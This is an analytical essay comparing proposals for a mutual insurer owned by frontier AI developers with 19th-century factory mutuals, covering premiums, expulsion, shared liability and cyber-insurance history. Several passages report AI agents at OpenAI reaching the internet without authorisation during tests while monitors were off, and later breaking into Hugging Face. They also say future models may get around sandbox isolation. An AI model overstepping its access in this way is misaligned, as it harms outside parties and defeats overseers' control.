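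Lawmakers are still experimenting with verifiers that developers would usually pay. Connecticut has passed a law setting up a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

### Trade secrets and rapid change

Trade secrecy did not prevent a useful investigation at OpenAI, but it limited what other companies could learn from it. The investigators' private report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

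The Boston company could keep its members anonymous in the oil survey because nearly a hundred mills took part. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so competitors could probably identify each one from the number of tests or the size of its models. An insurer could still collect the details privately and publish only the causes and remedies. Ball points out that developers who share safety information directly with each other may break antitrust law, so they would need an intermediary in any case.

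Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and he would rather regulate the whole company than each model. The mutuals likewise judged the mill and its managers without approving every new loom, so they could keep insuring factories as machines became faster and electric light replaced gas.

Sprinklers remained useful through those changes because the new machines did not change how water puts out a fire. Some AI safeguards may also outlast the models they were designed for. Cutting a test computer off from the internet should still help with next year's models, although they may be better at getting around it. Monitors and instructions depend more on how a particular model behaves, so developers would have to retest them after every important change to the model.

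Accidents can also develop quickly between inspections. At OpenAI, 46 days passed between an agent's first unauthorised internet access on May 26 and the break-in at Hugging Face. An inspector who visited every three months would have had about an even chance of arriving during that time, and would then have had to examine the right records. The attack lasted only a few days. But an inspector could have discovered beforehand that nobody had turned on the monitors for these tests, much as an inspector at a mill could find that somebody had shut off the water to the sprinklers.

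## Proposals for a mutual insurer owned by AI developers

An inspector who found that an AI developer had left its monitors off would need a way to make the company turn them on. The Factory mutuals could threaten not to renew a mill owner's policy. Several writers have proposed putting similar pressure on AI developers by making them buy insurance or pay for one another's accidents.

### Compulsory cover for catastrophes

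In his 2025 article, Trout proposes that governments require only the few companies that train the most advanced models to carry insurance. The policies would cover specified catastrophes, with a limit of about $2 billion or more for each developer. They would have to cover harms that insurers usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure or biological attacks. Insurers would also need a high financial strength rating.

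Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive insurer. Trout expects that the richest developers would otherwise choose one, leaving smaller companies to look for cover on their own.

He contrasts this with a law that would require many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harms. Insurers would compete, perhaps charge too little, and learn the cost of the cover only as claims came in. By contrast, an insurer with billions at stake on each policy would have to study the danger before issuing one.

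Ordinary insurers probably would not sell such large policies. After talking with them, Trout concluded that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects cover to be unavailable much beyond $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make existing insurers set up a joint pool if the developers don't. The pool would charge much more than a mutual and probably do less to prevent accidents.

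Either insurer would probably have no competitors, which Trout considers an advantage. When insurers compete, one can pay for safety research and then lose the safer customers to a cheaper rival. The mutual could also borrow engineers from its members.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could benefit from a law that created demand for AI insurance. He says that the company did not fund the research and that he finished it before he joined.

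By July 2026 Trout had made the mutual part of a larger arrangement. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues combine it with commercial insurance, catastrophe bonds and government cover for the largest losses. They expect ordinary insurers to supply expertise but not most of the money. The authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, but they were not speaking for their employers, so the paper is weak evidence that either company would join a mutual.

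### Other ways to share the cost

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money before paying all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. Those figures mostly measure a company's size, so a careful developer might owe as much as a careless one of the same size.

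The rule could still give companies a reason to pay for a competitor's safety precautions. The $5 billion developer in the earlier example would not spend $60 million a year to halve its 1 percent chance of a $20 billion accident, because its owners would save only $25 million a year. If four other developers shared the remaining $15 billion equally, the same precaution would save each of them about $19 million a year. Each could contribute $10 million a year and still save money, provided that victims could prove their claims.

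To limit moral hazard, Friedman would normally make the responsible company use up its own money before it received help. He also considers a lower threshold for cases where the company is close to a safety breakthrough or might fall into less scrupulous hands. Under the stricter threshold, very rich developers would seldom need help, so the rule would mainly encourage developers to watch their poorer competitors.

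*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, April 2025) proposes that developers be required to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would pay for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rare disasters. The pool could learn from frequent claims, as the Boston company learned from about three fires a month. But developers would have less reason to prevent one another's worst accidents if the government paid for them.

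Afroze would organise pools by the industries that use AI, starting with finance, health care and human resources. Sellers and users of AI systems would have to join if they exceeded a certain threshold, such as 10,000 AI-made employment decisions a year. Victims would not have to prove fault, and the pool could later recover money from members who had been negligent or broken its rules. A pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurance would cover losses above that.

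These arrangements differ in who would be in charge of inspection and expulsion. Parts of the comparison below are inferences from how each one would work.

| Proposal | Who inspects | Who can expel | What expulsion would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's mutual | The mutual's staff, perhaps with engineers on loan from members | The mutual, within the limits of antitrust law | Finding another approved insurer or stopping the activity that requires cover |
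| Friedman's shared liability | Developers, under agreements they make with one another | Nobody, although developers could set up a voluntary mutual that could drop a member | A developer dropped by the voluntary mutual would still owe its share of other companies' damages, without insurance for it |
| Stetler's three tiers | Probably the private insurers | Probably those insurers, by refusing cover | Losing cover that the law requires |
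| Afroze's industry pools | Professional managers | The pool, which could suspend a member's cover until it fixed the problem | Possibly having to stop using AI, depending on how the law treats companies without cover |

### What expulsion would do to a developer

Expulsion from the mutual would hardly hurt a rich developer unless the law required insurance. Anthropic could have replaced $2 billion of cover with 1.5 percent of the cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026. If insurance were compulsory, an expelled developer might have to stop training or selling its models, whereas a mill owner who lost his membership usually just had to pay more for insurance.

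A penalty that severe would be hard to use for ordinary faults, as the insurers of nuclear plants have found. The Boston company had milder options, such as taking a smaller share of a mill's insurance until the owner installed sprinklers. An AI mutual could not do this if the law required every developer to have the full $2 billion of cover. It would have to rely on deadlines and higher premiums, unless the law allowed reduced cover while a developer fixed a problem.

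Expelling a member would also cost the others money. A mutual with five equal members would lose a fifth of its premiums, whereas the Boston company of 1878 lost about 0.2 percent when it dropped a mill insured up to the limit.

However, the remaining members might win the expelled company's customers. Replying to critics in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) says that federal law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but does not protect boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude developers arbitrarily. It would need clear standards and good inspection records to defend an expulsion in court. This requirement would protect a careful newcomer, but a careless member could also sue to delay its expulsion.

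Governments could make expulsion less severe by keeping an insurers' pool open to developers that the mutual rejected. An expelled developer would then face higher premiums instead of a shutdown. This might make the mutual more willing to expel members, but a rich developer might prefer to pay the pool and carry on as before.

### Five members with $2 billion limits

Suppose five developers form a mutual and each buys $2 billion of cover. At 6 to 10 percent of the limit, each would pay $120 million to $200 million a year, giving the mutual an annual income of $600 million to $1 billion. That is 0.3 to 0.5 times the most it could lose on one member. Atkinson wanted a ratio of three to four, and even the Boston company of 1850–51 had 1.1. The real price might be quite different, because Trout reported the 6 to 10 percent rates for much smaller limits.

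Lowering the limit would not fix the ratio, because premiums would fall too. If all the members have the same limit and pay the same rate:

income ÷ limit = number of members × rate

The mutual would need 30 to 40 members to satisfy Atkinson's rule if it charged each member 10 percent of its coverage limit every year, or 50 to 67 members if it charged 6 percent. With only five members, it would have to charge 60 to 80 percent, and they might as well save the money themselves.

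The mutual could instead build up a reserve by returning no premiums at first. If each member independently had a 1 percent chance of a full claim each year, the chance of a claim occurring before the reserve could cover it would be about 14 percent at the lower rate and about 5 percent at the higher rate. These figures ignore expenses and investment income.

Until then, the mutual would depend on assessments. A full claim in the first year would leave it $1 billion to $1.4 billion short, so each member would owe another $200 million to $280 million. If members promised to pay five times their premiums in an emergency, as mill owners had, the mutual could raise enough for about two or three full claims. But a developer that had just caused a disaster might be unable to pay its share.

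Having only five members would strengthen each developer's incentive to operate safely. Each would bear 20 percent of its own insured loss, or $400 million of a $2 billion claim, whereas a mill insured up to the Boston company's limit bore 0.9 percent of its loss in 1850–51 and 0.19 percent in 1878. The other four developers would also each pay $400 million toward that claim, giving them a financial interest in the claimant's safety, although $400 million was only a little over two days' revenue for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

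A rich developer would still have less to lose from an accident than if it had no insurance, because the other developers would pay 80 percent of the first $2 billion of damages. This matters less for the worst accidents, since the developer would still have to pay $18.4 billion itself if victims could prove $20 billion of damages.

### One flaw, several claims

These calculations assume that accidents happen independently. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of deployments, which adds to ordinary insurers' fear that one fault could lead to thousands of claims. A developers' mutual could treat such a fault as a single accident by one member and pay no more than $2 billion for it.

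A flaw that several developers shared would be worse for the mutual. They might use the same contractor, as three did in the 2026 testing accidents, or rely on a safeguard that attackers learned to defeat everywhere. If all five members made full claims, the mutual would owe $10 billion, or 10 to 17 years of premiums. Each member would have to pay $2 billion, the same as its own loss, so pooling would protect nobody. Atkinson could reduce this danger by adding mills in other towns, but there are too few frontier developers to spread the risk this way.

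The mutual could limit its total payments for a single cause and buy reinsurance, but some losses would still be uncovered. Trout and colleagues want the government to cover losses that the industry cannot. In return, the government could charge premiums and set security requirements. It could also run classified tests of the models, which private inspectors could not do, and give the mutual summary scores. The terms would matter because government cover can create moral hazard. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has done so.

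### What happened with cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurance will probably do little for AI safety because it did little for computer security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and charge less to customers who used them. The market grew, but most insurers based premiums on a customer's revenue and industry. Their questionnaires could show that a company encrypted its data, but not whether it had done so properly.

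Insurers also had poor data because companies did not have to report most attacks. A surge in ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised them in 2019 and 2020. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Brokers and customers had pressed insurers to keep their assessments light. Even after an attack, the lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case people harmed by the attack used the information in court.

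Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity when employees log in. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives insurers more credit, arguing that their requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. But companies might install the required protections badly, so a better test would be whether insured companies suffered fewer successful attacks than similar uninsured companies.

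A developers' mutual could avoid some of these problems. If it had five members, it could inspect each one at $10 million a year for only 5 to 8 percent of its premiums. A member could not easily leave for a less demanding insurer if no other company sold the cover. But the members would own the mutual and could vote for lighter inspections. The mutual might also be as reluctant as the cyber insurers to record what went wrong.

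Trout argues that even roughly priced premiums would help, because basing them on a company's size would discourage developers from expanding too fast. The effect would probably be small, since a $200 million premium would be about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The insurer would have to rely mainly on inspections and conditions of cover to influence developers.

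Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents, although they admit that regulators would also struggle to identify the best safeguards. Reporting rules would also help a mutual by giving it more information about accidents at companies outside its membership.

### Rivals judging rivals

Developers know more about AI safety than most insurers or regulators, but they would not be neutral judges of one another. An engineer on loan to the mutual might see a competitor's unreleased model. Three of the five members could also outvote the other two and adopt standards that suited their own methods.

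Trout replies that no single member would control the board. Professional managers, like those who run the shipowners' clubs, could also handle inspections and keep members' secrets from the directors. That would make it harder for one developer to spy on or punish another, but it would not stop all five from agreeing to be lenient.

Developers who own a mutual insurer could have a financial reason to agree to keep safety standards low. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's precautions with the usual practice in its industry. If every developer takes modest precautions, each can argue that it followed usual practice. Trout acknowledges that an insurer covering a whole industry might therefore avoid research that would raise the standard. His preferred remedy is strict liability, which would hold developers liable for harm even if they had followed usual practice. Mill owners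 gained nothing from keeping one another's standards low, because their mutual had to pay for a burned mill no matter how other owners protected theirs.

### Setting prices without a loss history

Nobody has records of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Trout points out that nuclear insurers managed with little data. By the 1970s they were estimating one serious incident in about 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report estimated one in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right. Trout also says that testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant.

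This is encouraging, but reactors change far more slowly than AI models. Trout also found that insurers do badly with dangers they have not thought of. Terrorism in 2001 and business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared.

The mutual's own claims would be a poor guide to its risk for a long time. If each of five members had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe every year, there would be a 61 percent chance of no claims in the first ten years. If each member's annual risk were 0.1 percent, that chance would be 95 percent. After ten years without a claim, the mutual would not know whether premiums based on a 1 percent risk were reasonable or ten times too high.

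Covering only catastrophes would also deprive the mutual of small claims like those from which the Boston company learned about the dangers of lanterns and oil. It could make up for this by requiring members to report near misses, including tests in which a model broke its rules but harmed nobody. Trout and colleagues recommend keeping such records and changing the rules of evidence so that companies have less reason to hide them. Members might then report more honestly, but if the new rules kept those reports out of court, victims could lose evidence they needed to prove their claims.
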